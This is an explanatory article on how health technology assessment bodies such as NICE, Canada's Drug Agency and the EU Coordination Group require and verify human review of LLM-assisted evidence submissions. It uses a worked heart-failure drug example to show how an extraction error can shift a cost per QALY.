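# Human oversight of AI outputs in health technology assessment: what meaningful review requires and how it is verified

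## What is health technology assessment, and where does AI enter it?

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured appraisal of a treatment's benefits, harms and costs to help decide whether a health system should pay for it. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out these assessments. When NICE recommends a medicine, the National Health Service (NHS) normally has three months to fund it (NICE, 2022). NICE reports that it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year.

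Most of the evidence on a new medicine comes from its manufacturer, the "submitting organisation". The company sends NICE a systematic review of the relevant studies and a mathematical model of costs and health effects. Both require skill and take a long time to produce. In *The Evidence Synthesis Landscape Under Pressure*, a talk on literature reviews at the drug company Roche, Abogunrin (2026) cited a case study in which the average systematic review took 66 weeks and 881 hours of labour.

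Companies have begun to draft parts of these submissions with AI, and in particular with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that produce text or code in answer to instructions. NICE and other HTA bodies want people to oversee the result. What an overseer can catch differs from step to step, so it helps to follow one product through the process: an imaginary tablet for heart failure. (Appraising a product that itself contains AI, such as software that reads scans, is a different problem.)

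### From a question to a body of evidence

NICE first defines the question in a document called the scope, which sets out the population, intervention, comparators and outcomes (PICO). For the tablet, the population might be adults whose symptoms persist on standard drugs, the intervention the tablet added to usual care, the comparator usual care alone, and the outcomes survival, hospital admissions and quality of life. Comparators have to be established practice in the NHS. A company that picks the wrong comparator can do every later step correctly and still fail to answer the question in the scope.

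The company then needs a systematic review, which NICE defines as locating, including, appraising and synthesising the evidence on a clearly formulated question. Reviewers write a protocol beforehand, so that they cannot bend the rules once they have seen the results. The work runs in this order:

- **Search.** A specialist writes strings of search terms and runs them in several databases, which may return thousands of records.
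- **Screening.** Reviewers read titles and abstracts and discard what is plainly irrelevant. They read the full text of the rest against the inclusion criteria and log the reason for each exclusion.
- **Data extraction.** They copy each study's design, patients and results into a standard form.
- **Risk-of-bias assessment.** They judge whether the way a trial was run could have distorted its result, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were taking.
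- **Meta-analysis.** Where the studies are similar enough, a statistician pools their results into one estimate and examines how far they disagree.

If no trial has compared the tablet directly with a rival drug, the statistician may use a network meta-analysis, which compares the two through a treatment that both have been tested against.

An HTA review is more demanding than most academic reviews. Abogunrin points out that it has to cover costs, use of health services and quality of life as well as efficacy and safety, and that missing a study can invalidate the submission.

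### From evidence to a cost per QALY

Trials of the tablet might last two or three years, but NICE wants costs and effects counted over a patient's lifetime whenever a treatment changes survival. The company therefore has to build an economic model that extrapolates the trial results.

The model measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Each state of health has a weight, called a utility, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is a state as bad as death. States that people judge worse than death have negative weights. The modeller multiplies the time spent in each state by its utility, so four years at a utility of 0.8 make 3.2 QALYs.

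A common design is the Markov model, in which patients move between a few health states in fixed cycles, with a set probability for every move. Suppose the heart-failure model has three states (stable, severe and dead) and a cycle of one year. On usual care, a stable patient has a 20% chance each year of becoming severe and a 5% chance of dying. A severe patient has a 25% chance of dying each year and does not recover. Of 10,000 patients who start out stable, 7,500 are still stable after one cycle, 2,000 are severe and 500 have died. After two cycles the numbers are 5,625, 3,000 and 1,375. If the model runs until all patients have died, the average patient spends 4 years in the stable state and 3.2 in the severe one. With utilities of 0.8 for the stable state and 0.5 for the severe one, the total is 4 × 0.8 + 3.2 × 0.5 = 4.8 QALYs.

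Now let the tablet cut the yearly chance of becoming severe from 20% to 15%. The average patient spends 5 years stable and 3 years severe, which comes to 5.5 QALYs. If the tablet adds £21,000 to the lifetime cost of care, the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), the extra cost divided by the extra QALYs, is

£21,000 ÷ (5.5 − 4.8) = £30,000 per QALY gained.

These figures are all invented, and a real model for NICE would also discount future costs and QALYs by 3.5% a year. An ICER of £30,000 would fall within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY that NICE now applies, but a small input error could move it outside. If someone types 17% where the evidence supports 15%, the gain shrinks to 0.38 QALYs and, at the same extra cost, the ICER rises to £55,000. The spreadsheet would still run, and the result would not look like an error.

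### The checks that people already made

The usual safeguard in a literature review is double review, in which two people do the same task without seeing each other's answers and then resolve any differences. NICE asks for more than one reviewer to assess every record that the search retrieves. *Selection of studies*, from JBI, an international organisation for evidence-based healthcare, calls for two or more people to screen independently at both the abstract and full-text stages, with a third to break ties. The handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, is slightly less strict. The passage quoted in Booth's *Study Selection* allows one person to discard irrelevant titles and abstracts but requires two to decide independently on the full texts.

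Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently, because those numbers go directly into the pooled result. It calls the same practice highly desirable for descriptions of the studies. Single review with verification takes less work, as one person extracts the data and another checks the finished form against the paper.

The two arrangements offer different protection. If each of two screeners misses one relevant study in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same study only about once in a hundred. That calculation doesn't apply to a verifier, who starts from an existing answer. Double-checking also leaves many errors in human work. In the randomised trial *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis*, it lowered the error rate, counted study by study, from about 65% to 45% for drug trials and from about 60% to 40%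 for trials of other treatments. The remaining errors matter when comparing AI with "human accuracy".

Economic models are checked differently. The company has to justify the model's structure, describe its quality assurance and report how it validated the results. NICE does not accept the use of the same structure in an earlier submission as justification. NICE's *Developing the guidance*, the manual's chapter on process, requires a working model with full access to its code. The submission then goes to an external assessment group (EAG), which NICE describes as independent and academic, to review the evidence and report to the committee. NICE sends the company any requests for clarification or further analysis within 21 days, and the company has 14 days to reply. The EAG writes a critique, often with its own changes to the model, and the company checks the critique for factual errors. Finally,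 the independent committee, which also hears from clinical and patient experts, decides whether to recommend the tablet.

The EAG's critique matters because NICE says it will not validate a submission itself. ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), an analysis by the drug companies' trade body, found that the ICER behind the committee's decision was closer to the EAG's figure in 70% of topics in 2024–2025, up from 55% the year before. This does not prove the EAG right each time, but it shows that the critique regularly changes the ICER. In an ordinary single-medicine appraisal, however, the EAG mostly works from the company's review and does not repeat it, so it can miss an error in one extracted figure while concentrating on the model's larger assumptions.

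### What AI now does at each step

AI came into this process through screening. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* (Tóth, Berek and colleagues, 2024) found 123 studies on automating reviews in a PubMed search in November 2022, and 89 of them dealt with screening titles and abstracts. *Technical Aspects Of Artificial-Intelligence-Based Tools Applied In Health Technology Assessment Processes* (Komoda, Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) found that 59 of 61 publications up to February 2022 concerned evidence synthesis, and two-thirds concerned the selection of studies.

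These older tools use machine learning to sort records, and their output is a label, a score or a ranking. Many of them count the words in an abstract, ignoring word order, and score its relevance by comparing it with abstracts that people have already accepted or rejected. A classifier uses the score to propose which records should be read in full, while a ranking tool lists the records most likely to be relevant first. In active learning, reviewers start with a small set of known relevant studies and screen records in order of predicted relevance. The software retrains on their decisions, and the process continues until new relevant records become unlikely.

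LLMs considerably widened the range of tasks. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a January 2025 meeting of HTA bodies and companies. It describes a shift from tools trained for a single task to general models that people can use off the shelf. The most common uses it lists are writing search strings, screening abstracts, extracting data, running network meta-analyses, and building or adapting economic models. The table lists these uses alongside the older tools. Its last column draws on NICE's position statement *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024), which NICE has since amended to cite work from 2025, and on Abogunrin's account of practice at Roche.

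| Step | Older machine learning (studies in Tóth and colleagues, of 123) | LLMs | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and protocol | Not counted | Draft a protocol | In use at Roche; people set the eligibility criteria |
| Search | Suggests and refines search terms (19) | Write search strings | One of the better-established uses, according to NICE |
| Screening | Classifies or ranks records (89 on abstracts, 6 on full texts) | Suggest whether to include a study | The most studied use; better established, according to NICE |
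| Data extraction | Finds data in a paper (13) | Fill in the extraction form | Less well established, according to NICE |
| Risk of bias | Assesses methods (9) | Pull out the details an assessor needs | Abogunrin reserves the assessment for people |
| Meta-analysis | Selects or applies a method (2) | Write the analysis code | Less well established, according to NICE |
| Economic model | Shortens the running time of simulations (not counted) | Propose a structure; write, update or replicate the model | Early research |
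| Report | Summarises results (2) | Draft text and lay summaries | In use for drafts; people approve the text |

Tóth and colleagues found limited adoption in real reviews even for screening tools, and NICE notes that listing a use of AI does not amount to endorsing it. Abogunrin groups uses of AI by how much of the work people still do. Where AI assists and people make every consequential decision, he thinks HTA bodies are increasingly willing to accept the work if the company documents its validation. He calls acceptance "emerging" for steps that run with no person checking each record, and not yet established for AI agents that run a whole review and show people only the final output. This assessment comes from a company that makes submissions to HTA bodies, though it is fairly sober. When his team compared fourteen commercial review tools, none scored high on acceptance for HTA, and most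 accuracy claims came from the vendors.

The use of AI in economic modelling is the least settled. According to NICE, early case studies suggest that LLMs can closely reproduce the results of published models when those models are simple and well documented, but nobody has yet shown how reliable this is across different diseases and types of model. NICE has also run a modelling project. In its plans for 2026/27, NICE writes that it believes industry is already using AI for several HTA tasks. The HTA bodies that receive companies' submissions vary much more, and Trowman and colleagues found some whose staff had no access to generative AI.

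### Why the reviewer's task changes

A ranking tool puts abstracts in a better order, but the reviewer still reads them. An LLM produces work that looks finished, such as a completed extraction form, a paragraph of results or a model that runs. A colleague's draft often has gaps and hesitant wording where the author was unsure. LLM output tends to read equally well throughout, and a wrong hazard ratio in an extraction form looks no different from a correct one.

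The number of decisions makes review even harder. Software can now screen thousands of abstracts in minutes, according to Abogunrin, but a person checking those decisions still has to read at human speed. Wrongly excluded studies are especially hard to find because no later step refers back to them.

The errors themselves can be of an unfamiliar kind. A tired extractor may copy a number from the wrong row, but will seldom cite a paper that does not exist; the team behind KiaKia, Roche's in-house review tool, thought the risk serious enough to make "no fabricated references" a design principle. Abogunrin also warns that AI errors may be systematic where human slips are more random. If an LLM misreads one eligibility criterion, it may misread it for every study in the pile, and a second pass by the same model may well repeat the mistake. The once-in-a-hundred arithmetic of double review fails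 in that case. (Two people can share a misreading too, if the protocol is vague, so human independence was never perfect.)

A reviewer who has worked with a colleague for years also learns where that colleague tends to make mistakes. It is harder to learn this about software. Some generative tools give different answers to identical inputs, and Abogunrin recalls that a product his team assessed in the first quarter of a year was meaningfully different by the third.

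## What do assessment bodies ask for when they require human oversight?

HTA bodies have set out their requirements for human oversight in short statements of principle. They specify fairly precisely who is responsible for an AI-assisted submission and what it must disclose, but give much less guidance on how a person should check the output or how many errors may remain afterwards.

### A "capable and informed" person

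NICE published its position statement on 15 August 2024, and other HTA bodies have since built on it. The statement's central principle is that AI should augment human involvement, not replace it. NICE explains this as "having a capable and informed human in the loop". A person is "in the loop" when they take part in an automated process and can intervene in it.

NICE does not define "capable" or "informed". For the heart-failure tablet, the words could describe a statistician who knows the trials well or an analyst who has had an afternoon's training on the software. The one example NICE gives is "careful technical and external validation" of the AI method, with the results presented in the submission. Validation measures how well a method performs on test cases, but cannot show that a particular output is right. An LLM that extracts 97% of figures correctly in a test may still get the tablet's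 main survival result wrong. A company could therefore send NICE a thorough validation report without anyone having compared the extracted figures with the trial papers.

NICE is clearer about responsibility. A company that uses AI has to declare it, explain its choice of method and report how it used the method, "including human input". The company remains accountable for everything in the submission, including wrong figures produced by a vendor's software. NICE also wants companies to use AI only where it brings demonstrable value, and to present a more common and explainable method first if one might be robust.

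The most specific checks apply to AI methods that estimate how well one treatment works compared with another. NICE considers this a higher-risk use because the estimate can strongly influence the decision. It wants companies to test how far the result depends on their assumptions and to compare it with results from other suitable methods and with the available clinical evidence. For machine learning, NICE ideally wants independent analysts to test the method on simulated data, following a plan fixed in advance and without seeing the real outcomes. These checks can expose errors that a careful reader would miss, but they were designed for statistical estimation and are of little help with an LLM that fills in data extraction forms.

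Canada's Drug Agency (2025) aligned its position statement with all of NICE's positions. The statement repeats NICE's phrase about a capable and informed human almost word for word, along with the rules on declaration and accountability. The main changes are a Canadian definition of AI, references to Canadian law and some additional points on ethics. The agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence of consensus than two independently written statements would be.

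### Oversight throughout the work

The EU has gone further on when oversight should happen. In a joint clinical assessment (JCA), member states assess the clinical evidence on a new treatment together, but each country still makes its own decisions on price and funding. The treatment's developer supplies a dossier of evidence. On 15 July 2026, the member states' HTA Coordination Group adopted its first principles on using AI to prepare these dossiers, according to Cytel's *The EU HTA AI Guidance Has Arrived* (2026). The European Commission lists the document, which is only a few pages long, as *General Principles on the use of Artificial Intelligence in the preparation of the JCA dossier*. It covers all machine learning models, including LLMs and the older screening tools.

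The HTA Coordination Group wants human oversight "maintained throughout any steps which are assisted by AI" and rules out fully automating any step "without a human being ultimately responsible for the quality and accuracy" (quoted by McCool in *HTA Coordination Group issues guidance on AI use in Joint Clinical Assessment*).

These are different requirements. Suppose a tool screens 5,000 abstracts for the heart-failure review, nobody reads any of its decisions, and the company's head of evidence signs the dossier. There is a person responsible for the quality of the screening, so the company might argue that it has met the second requirement. It would struggle to claim that it had maintained oversight throughout the step. Read together, the two sentences seem to require some human involvement in screening as well as a signature, but they leave open how many of the 5,000 decisions a person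 has to see. (Researchers also disagree about whether some steps could safely run without such checks.)

The group adds the more practical condition that it should remain possible to verify whether the work complies with existing methodological guidance. For example, if that guidance calls for a reason for every excluded study, a tool that returns only a list of included studies would presumably be inadequate.

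Canada's Drug Agency has since become more explicit too. The law firm Smart & Biggar notes that in July 2026 the agency published guidance on real-world evidence, which comes from data on patients in routine care. Much of this data sits in doctors' notes and scan reports, and companies can use AI to turn it into variables for analysis. McCool's *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA* reports that the agency wants active oversight throughout the process, not "cursory sign off" at the end. Mondaq's summary, *AI-Generated RWE*, says the people involved should also be "appropriately qualified".

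This comes closest to describing oversight that would not count. However, it covers data extracted from health records, not results that an LLM extracts from published trials. The agency also wants established methods, including extraction by people, to remain the main approach wherever they can give robust results.

### What goes on record

The EU principles are the most detailed on documentation. A dossier has to give the AI tool's name, version, date, developer and intended purpose. Health technology developers should keep their prompts and provide them if asked during the assessment, and the group considers it good practice to document any changes made to a commercial tool. Health technology developers also have to identify outputs and judgements that are "either AI-generated or AI-informed". If an LLM proposed that a trial was at low risk of bias and a reviewer agreed, the rating would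 presumably need a label. They do not have to disclose using AI for spelling and grammar.

Most of these items describe the software. McCool's account of the principles contains no equivalent items about the human review, such as who checked the output, what they compared it with and how many errors they corrected. An assessor could therefore have the exact prompt used to produce a hazard ratio and still not know whether anyone had checked the figure against the trial report.

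NICE asks for an account of "human input", which could cover all of this, but a company might also satisfy the request with a sentence saying that experienced reviewers checked the output. The Canadian guidance of July 2026 is more specific. It asks for the extraction and adjudication procedures and the expertise of the annotators, whose reading of the records is the reference for judging the AI. An assessor can learn something from this about the quality of the validation, but less about who reviewed the data used in the analysis. NICE also refers companies to reporting checklists, including ELEVATE-GenAI.

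### Who has to follow these texts

The EU principles apply to the companies that prepare dossiers but not to the assessors who read them, even though an assessor using an LLM to summarise a dossier could make the same kinds of mistake.

NICE's statement applies more widely, because its definition of submitting organisations includes external assessment groups (EAGs). An EAG that used an LLM to check the tablet's economic model would have to declare it, just as the manufacturer would. NICE sets out its plans for its own staff separately, in *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, its plan for 2026/27. It aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030, partly through AI, and to give all staff generative AI tools and core training. In slides for a clinical audience in the south-west of England, NICE (2026) outlined how it runs its AI experiments. The team defines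 its metrics beforehand, optimises a model on one part of the data, tests it on independent data and compares the results with human work. This procedure is more definite than what NICE asks of companies in its position statement, but it applies to experiments, not to the routine production of guidance.

Most of the statement's provisions are worded with "should". The statement is separate from NICE's methods manual, which NICE would consider updating if AI made that necessary. The later principles for economic models in NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) are explicitly advisory.

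Guidance elsewhere is patchy. *Global Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Health Technology Assessment*, a conference abstract, lists guidance documents from Germany, France, Norway, Finland and Belgium, as well as England, Canada and the EU, but guidance on AI from an HTA body does not always set rules for submissions. For example, *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2025), from the French HTA body HAS, is for health and social care professionals who use generative AI in their work, not for companies preparing evidence. In Australia, the committee that assesses medicines had published no guidance on AI in HTA by April 2025, according to Inizio's *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Evidence and Dossier Developments by HTA bodies*.

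Organisations that set standards for systematic reviews have filled part of the gap. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence have jointly endorsed guidelines called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). *Setting the Bar Without a Number* (Martin, Simon and Fox) summarises the RAISE requirements as human oversight, transparent reporting and context-specific validation. Validation must be context-specific because good results on one kind of material may not hold for another. For example, a tool that reliably finds drug trials may do badly with quality-of-life studies, and an HTA review needs both.

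None of the four organisations decides what a health system pays for, so a company can ignore RAISE without breaking an HTA body's rules. Doing so would be unwise, because NICE tells companies to reduce the risks of AI by following established guidance, and names Cochrane as a source.

### Does the EU AI Act require oversight of these tools?

The EU principles remind developers that their use of AI must comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limitations and to disregard or override its output. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking independently. The NICE and Canadian position statements do not mention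 automation bias.

All this applies only to high-risk systems. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, gives medical devices, vehicles, law enforcement and emotion recognition as examples. On an ordinary reading, Article 14 does not cover the tools that companies use to prepare HTA evidence. The Act's list of high-risk uses does include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether individuals are eligible for healthcare services, but HTA concerns whole groups of patients, and a tool that screens abstracts or drafts an economic model does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. A company would need legal advice for an unusual case, such as software that also serves as a medical device. England is outside the EU in any case, so a company cannot rely on the Act to learn what NICE expects.

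Article 14 can still be useful as a model. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), writing about automated decisions in general, warned that simply adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. The warning concerns cases where the overseer lacks real control over the system. A later checklist (EDPS, 2026) lists features that could make oversight more effective. The EDPS did not design it as a test of legal compliance, and it does not settle where the law requires oversight.

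### How the texts compare

The table compares the main texts. Its entries for the EU principles, the Canadian guidance of July 2026 and RAISE are based on the published accounts already cited.

| Text | Who reviews | What they review | How thoroughly | Acceptable error level | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, 2024, and Canada's Drug Agency, 2025 | A "capable and informed" person | Any use of AI in the evidence | Not specified; extra checks for treatment effects | No figure | Use of AI, choice of method, human input, risks |
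| Canada's Drug Agency, July 2026 | Appropriately qualified people | Data that AI extracts from health records | Actively, throughout the process | No figure; companies report performance | Model and version, procedures, annotators' expertise, validation results |
| EU Coordination Group, July 2026 | A person responsible for quality and accuracy | Every AI-assisted step of the dossier | "Throughout" each step | No figure | Tool, version, date, developer and purpose; labels on AI output; prompts on request |
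| RAISE | People, not further specified | AI used in evidence synthesis | Not specified; validation has to fit the context | No figure | Transparent reporting |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People able to understand and override the system | High-risk systems only | In proportion to the risk, autonomy and context | No figure | Not covered in this article |

The texts agree most on accountability, which is also the easiest thing to require because a company can name a responsible person without changing how anyone works. They differ on timing. The two documents from July 2026 ask for more than the earlier statements do, but two examples are weak evidence of a trend.

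### The missing number

Martin and colleagues searched for numerical standards and report that HTA bodies have still not published thresholds for the performance of AI in literature reviews. Their abstract is for ISPOR Europe, a health economics conference due to take place in November 2026. They used an AI web crawler to update their search and do not mention a human check of what it retrieved, so they may have missed a document. They are right about the central texts, though. Neither NICE's statement nor the Canadian one of April 2025 contains a threshold, and McCool and Cytel mention none in their accounts of the EU principles.

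The paper also describes a consensus among NICE, Canada's Drug Agency and IQWiG, Germany's HTA institute, that AI tools must be non-inferior to review by two people and must have very high sensitivity (the share of relevant studies that a tool finds). This is harder to confirm, because neither condition appears in the NICE statement or its Canadian counterpart. The claim may be an inference from the existing rules on double review, or it may be based mainly on IQWiG.

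Even if HTA bodies agreed on non-inferiority as the standard, they would also have to agree on a margin to make it usable. In a clinical trial, a treatment is non-inferior if it is not worse than the comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. If two human screeners together find 98% of relevant studies, a margin of one percentage point would require the AI to find at least 97%, with enough data to rule out a lower figure, while a margin of five points would require only 93%. If HTA bodies don't set the margin, each company can choose one that its tool meets.

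A threshold for the tool would also not measure how well the reviewer finds its errors. Suppose an LLM fills in 400 figures for the heart-failure review and gets 20 of them (5%) wrong. If the reviewer's detection rate (the share of those errors that they find) is 60%, 8 errors remain after review; if it is 20%, 16 remain. The tool's accuracy and the statement that a person reviewed the output are the same in both cases. An HTA body that wanted to regulate the quality of the finished evidence would need to know how many errors remain, and none of these texts sets a limit on that number.

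### Should there be one?

One good reason not to set a single number is that some errors matter much more than others. In the heart-failure model, one mistyped probability nearly doubled the ICER, whereas a misspelt author's name would not have affected it. So a submission with one error in 400 figures can be worse than a submission with ten.

NICE already takes this approach to other kinds of evidence. It states at the outset of its real-world evidence framework that the framework "does not set minimum standards for the acceptability of evidence". Since September 2025 the framework has called for validation studies of methods that turn unstructured records into data (Walker, *NICE updates real-world evidence framework to include new guidance on unstructured data*), but it sets no pass mark.

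The framework illustrates this with an example that does not involve AI. In a study of chronic lung disease, researchers identified flare-ups from codes and prescriptions in patients' records. NICE (2025) reports that 86% of the flare-ups identified were genuine, but that the method found only 63% of those that occurred. A general threshold of 90% would have ruled the data out. Under NICE's approach, the researchers report the figures and consider how the missing cases could affect the result. In another example, a comparison of two lung cancer drugs, researchers suspected that the records understated how many patients had cancer in the brain or spinal cord. They calculated that the true figure would have to be 40% higher to eliminate the estimated benefit, which is more informative for a committee than an accuracy score.

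Double data extraction by people still leaves errors in many studies. A strict limit on errors would therefore exclude much of the evidence that HTA bodies accept today, while a limit set at the human error rate would officially allow many mistakes.

A threshold can also be impossible to verify in a single review. Suppose an HTA body required tools to find 99% of relevant studies, and a tool found all 30 in the heart-failure review. A tool that misses 9% of relevant studies would still have about a 6% chance of finding all 30, because 0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.06. To show 99% sensitivity with the usual 95% confidence, a company would need about 300 relevant studies with no misses. Few reviews are that large, so the company would have to use evidence from other reviews, where the tool may perform differently.

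Finally, AI software changes quickly, which is why NICE says it prefers a flexible framework to a rigid plan. A numerical threshold based on 2024 tools would probably be too lenient for current ones.

These arguments count against a universal threshold, but an open standard also causes problems. A company cannot tell how much checking will satisfy NICE, and an EAG has no agreed basis for calling a review inadequate. The consultancy Inizio wrote that companies rarely used AI tools in actual dossiers because they feared that HTA bodies would not accept the methods. NICE now believes that industry is using them, so that caution may have faded, but the uncertainty behind it remains. Vague rules can also benefit careless companies, because a submission can use "human input" to describe both a reviewer who checked every figure and one who skimmed the form.

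As a middle course, an HTA body could let the company set its own error target but require it to state in advance which errors would matter, how many it would accept and how it would measure them. The company would then report the result whether or not it met the target. NICE already uses predefined metrics in its in-house experiments, and it asks for pre-specified simulations when machine learning is used to estimate treatment effects. If companies also had to set targets for literature reviews and model building, an EAG could challenge any that were too lenient.

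NICE could address this in its "AI Methods for Evidence" framework, which it says will "build on and supersede" the position statement. In late September 2026 NICE still described the framework as in development, and the delivery plan gives March 2027 as the deadline. NICE intends it to be a living document that starts with principles for all uses of AI and guidance for the uses it considers most pressing. The general principles will probably have to stay broad, but the guidance on particular uses could be more exact, because the errors that matter in screening abstracts differ from those that matter in an economic model.

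## What makes a review of AI output substantive?

Suppose an LLM fills in the extraction form for the main trial of the heart-failure tablet and enters a hazard ratio of 0.72 for worsening to the severe state. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, so 0.72 means patients on the tablet worsened at a 28% lower rate than patients on usual care. The number appears in the trial paper, but it comes from an interim analysis, which the statisticians ran partway through the trial. The final analysis, two pages later, gives 0.83.

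The error would change the cost per QALY. If the yearly risk on usual care is 20%, as in the earlier model, the risk on the tablet is 1 − 0.8^0.72, or about 15%, with a hazard ratio of 0.72, and about 17% with a hazard ratio of 0.83. That difference in risk is the same error that nearly doubled the ICER earlier.

A nominal reviewer searches the PDF for "0.72", finds it and marks it as checked. The search would have caught an invented number, but it had no real chance of catching this one. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on clinical AI, warns that this kind of checkpoint can meet the procedural requirement while leaving the AI's influence on the result largely unchanged.

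In a substantive review, a competent person compares the output with its source or purpose and can correct or reject it. Here, the reviewer starts from the protocol, which requires the final analysis of all randomised patients. The reviewer sees the word "interim" in the heading above the 0.72 and looks for the later result. They then change the entry to 0.83, record why, and check whether the LLM also took interim results from the other trials.

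Similar confusion occurs in real extractions. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company HopeAI, used a system of several LLMs to extract results from 30 cancer trials. Of the 741 entries the system labelled as high confidence, 71 were wrong. The team traced 50 of these errors to poor source material, such as blurred figures, or to confusion between versions of a result, for example where the data cut-off was unclear.

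*Clinical trials with interim analyses* (Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for standard terms by statisticians from industry, universities and regulators, advises against calling an analysis "final". If a trial meets its success criterion at an interim analysis, that analysis settles the hypothesis test, and the statisticians would call it "confirmatory". Later "updated" analyses use more data but can be biased, for instance if patients on usual care have since switched to the new drug. An HTA body might rely on either. If the tablet's trial had met its criterion early, 0.72 would be a defensible choice. The reviewer would have to choose between the two analyses if the protocol specified only "the hazard ratio".

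### Verification and judgement

Frederickson's abstract for ISPOR Europe 2026, *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, separates two tasks. In verification, a person checks whether an output matches a target that someone fixed in advance, for example whether the right hazard ratio is on the form. In judgement, a person chooses which target or trade-off suits the decision, for example which hazard ratio to use. The analysis is conceptual and did not test reviewers, but it explains why adding more reviewers does not resolve some disagreements.

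Frederickson classifies data extraction as verification, along with confirming that a study meets an eligibility criterion. Two competent people with the same protocol and paper should agree on the tablet's hazard ratio, and if they don't, a third can usually show which of them misread something. This only works when the extraction form specifies which analysis to use, as the 0.72 shows.

Deciding whether to keep a borderline study during screening requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose an abstract describes adults with heart failure but omits which drugs they were taking, and a screener puts the chance that the study is relevant at 20%. If missing a relevant study is k times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, the screener should keep any study whose chance of relevance exceeds 1/(1 + k). For an HTA submission, where one missing study can do serious damage, k might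 be 19, so the threshold is 5% and the screener should keep the study. For a quick internal overview, k might be 2, so the threshold is about 33% and the screener should exclude it.

Two screeners can therefore disagree even if neither has misread the abstract. A third can break the tie for that record, but will do so according to a private view of how bad a missed study would be. Because nobody has set k, a different panel might vote the other way on an identical abstract. Frederickson concludes that an extra reviewer does not solve the problem unless the team makes its decision rule and trade-off explicit. The same problem weakens the common practice of validating AI by measuring how often it agrees with people, since high agreement may only show that the software reproduces one team's unstated preferences.

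Ren and colleagues' screening system runs several LLM agents with different instructions. One agent, the "strict regulator", is told to prefer missing an eligible trial to admitting an ineligible one. Another, the "permissive clinician", is told to accept trials on clinical intent even if the wording is imperfect. When the agents still disagree after several rounds, a person decides. In a rerun of a published review of bowel cancer treatments, the agents failed to agree on 100 of 1,784 records, and two human reviewers judged 24 of these eligible. This is a sensible way to find the difficult records, but reviewers still have to decide how strict to be.

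Detailed criteria do not always remove the problem. In a separate test by the same team, three people independently screened 2,245 lung cancer trials and reached a kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The criteria said that reviewers "may include" trials that did not mention patients' general fitness or genetic status. Reviewers could follow that wording and still make different decisions about the same trial, which could account for some of the disagreement.

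Population similarity is even harder to judge. Suppose the company wants to compare the tablet with a rival drug through a network meta-analysis, and the patients in the rival's trial were on average ten years older. A reviewer can verify the ages, but whether the populations are similar enough depends on whether age alters the drugs' effects and how much distortion the committee would accept to have a comparison at all.

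If the team writes its rules down first, much of this becomes verification. The protocol could require screeners to keep every abstract that does not clearly rule a study out, and it could limit the difference in average age to five years, with a second analysis without the limit. A reviewer can then check whether the team followed those rules. Somebody still has to defend the five years, but the EAG can now see the choice and challenge it. Frederickson therefore wants reports to specify which of the two functions each person performed.

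### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things that anyone overseeing an AI system must have: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the required level depends on the context. Their scheme, Frederickson's distinction and recent writing on clinical AI together suggest six practical conditions for HTA. The support for these conditions is mostly argument, and none of these works measures how much each condition would add to a review of HTA evidence.

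By definition, verification requires a stated target. Without one, 0.72 and 0.83 would both pass, because each matches something in the paper.

The reviewer also needs access to the source. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* makes oversight depend on whether the clinician can inspect the underlying clinical information, and the HTA equivalent is the full trial paper with its supplements. Ren and colleagues' system cuts papers into short clips and gives the LLM only those relevant to the value it has to find, which lowers computing costs. But if a reviewer worked from the same clips, and the words "at the planned interim analysis" fell just outside one of them, the 0.72 would look correct even to a careful reader.

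Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes their other conditions easier to meet, not as a separate condition. A reviewer who doesn't know what an interim analysis is can see a number labelled as one and still approve it. Subject knowledge may not be enough, since according to the gastroenterology article the overseer should also understand how the system tends to fail. Sterz and colleagues suggest training that exposes people to the system's actual errors. A reviewer who has seen an LLM take the first hazard ratio in a paper will read past the first one when checking the output.

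Nearly every account of substantive review mentions time. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, which summarises a commentary by van de Sande and two colleagues, lists time alongside knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. If a company gives an analyst two eight-hour days to check 2,000 extracted values, the analyst has about 29 seconds for each. That is enough to find "0.72" on a page, but rarely enough to read the table around it and compare it with the protocol.

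A reviewer should also form an independent view, because seeing an answer first can affect how they read the evidence. Sterz and colleagues describe this as anchoring, where people notice what fits the number in front of them. They suggest showing the AI's output only after the reviewer has reached a conclusion. For the tablet, a reviewer who extracted the hazard ratio without seeing the form would write down 0.83, and the mismatch would expose the error. This takes almost as much work as doing the extraction by hand, so a company may want to reserve it for the values that matter most.

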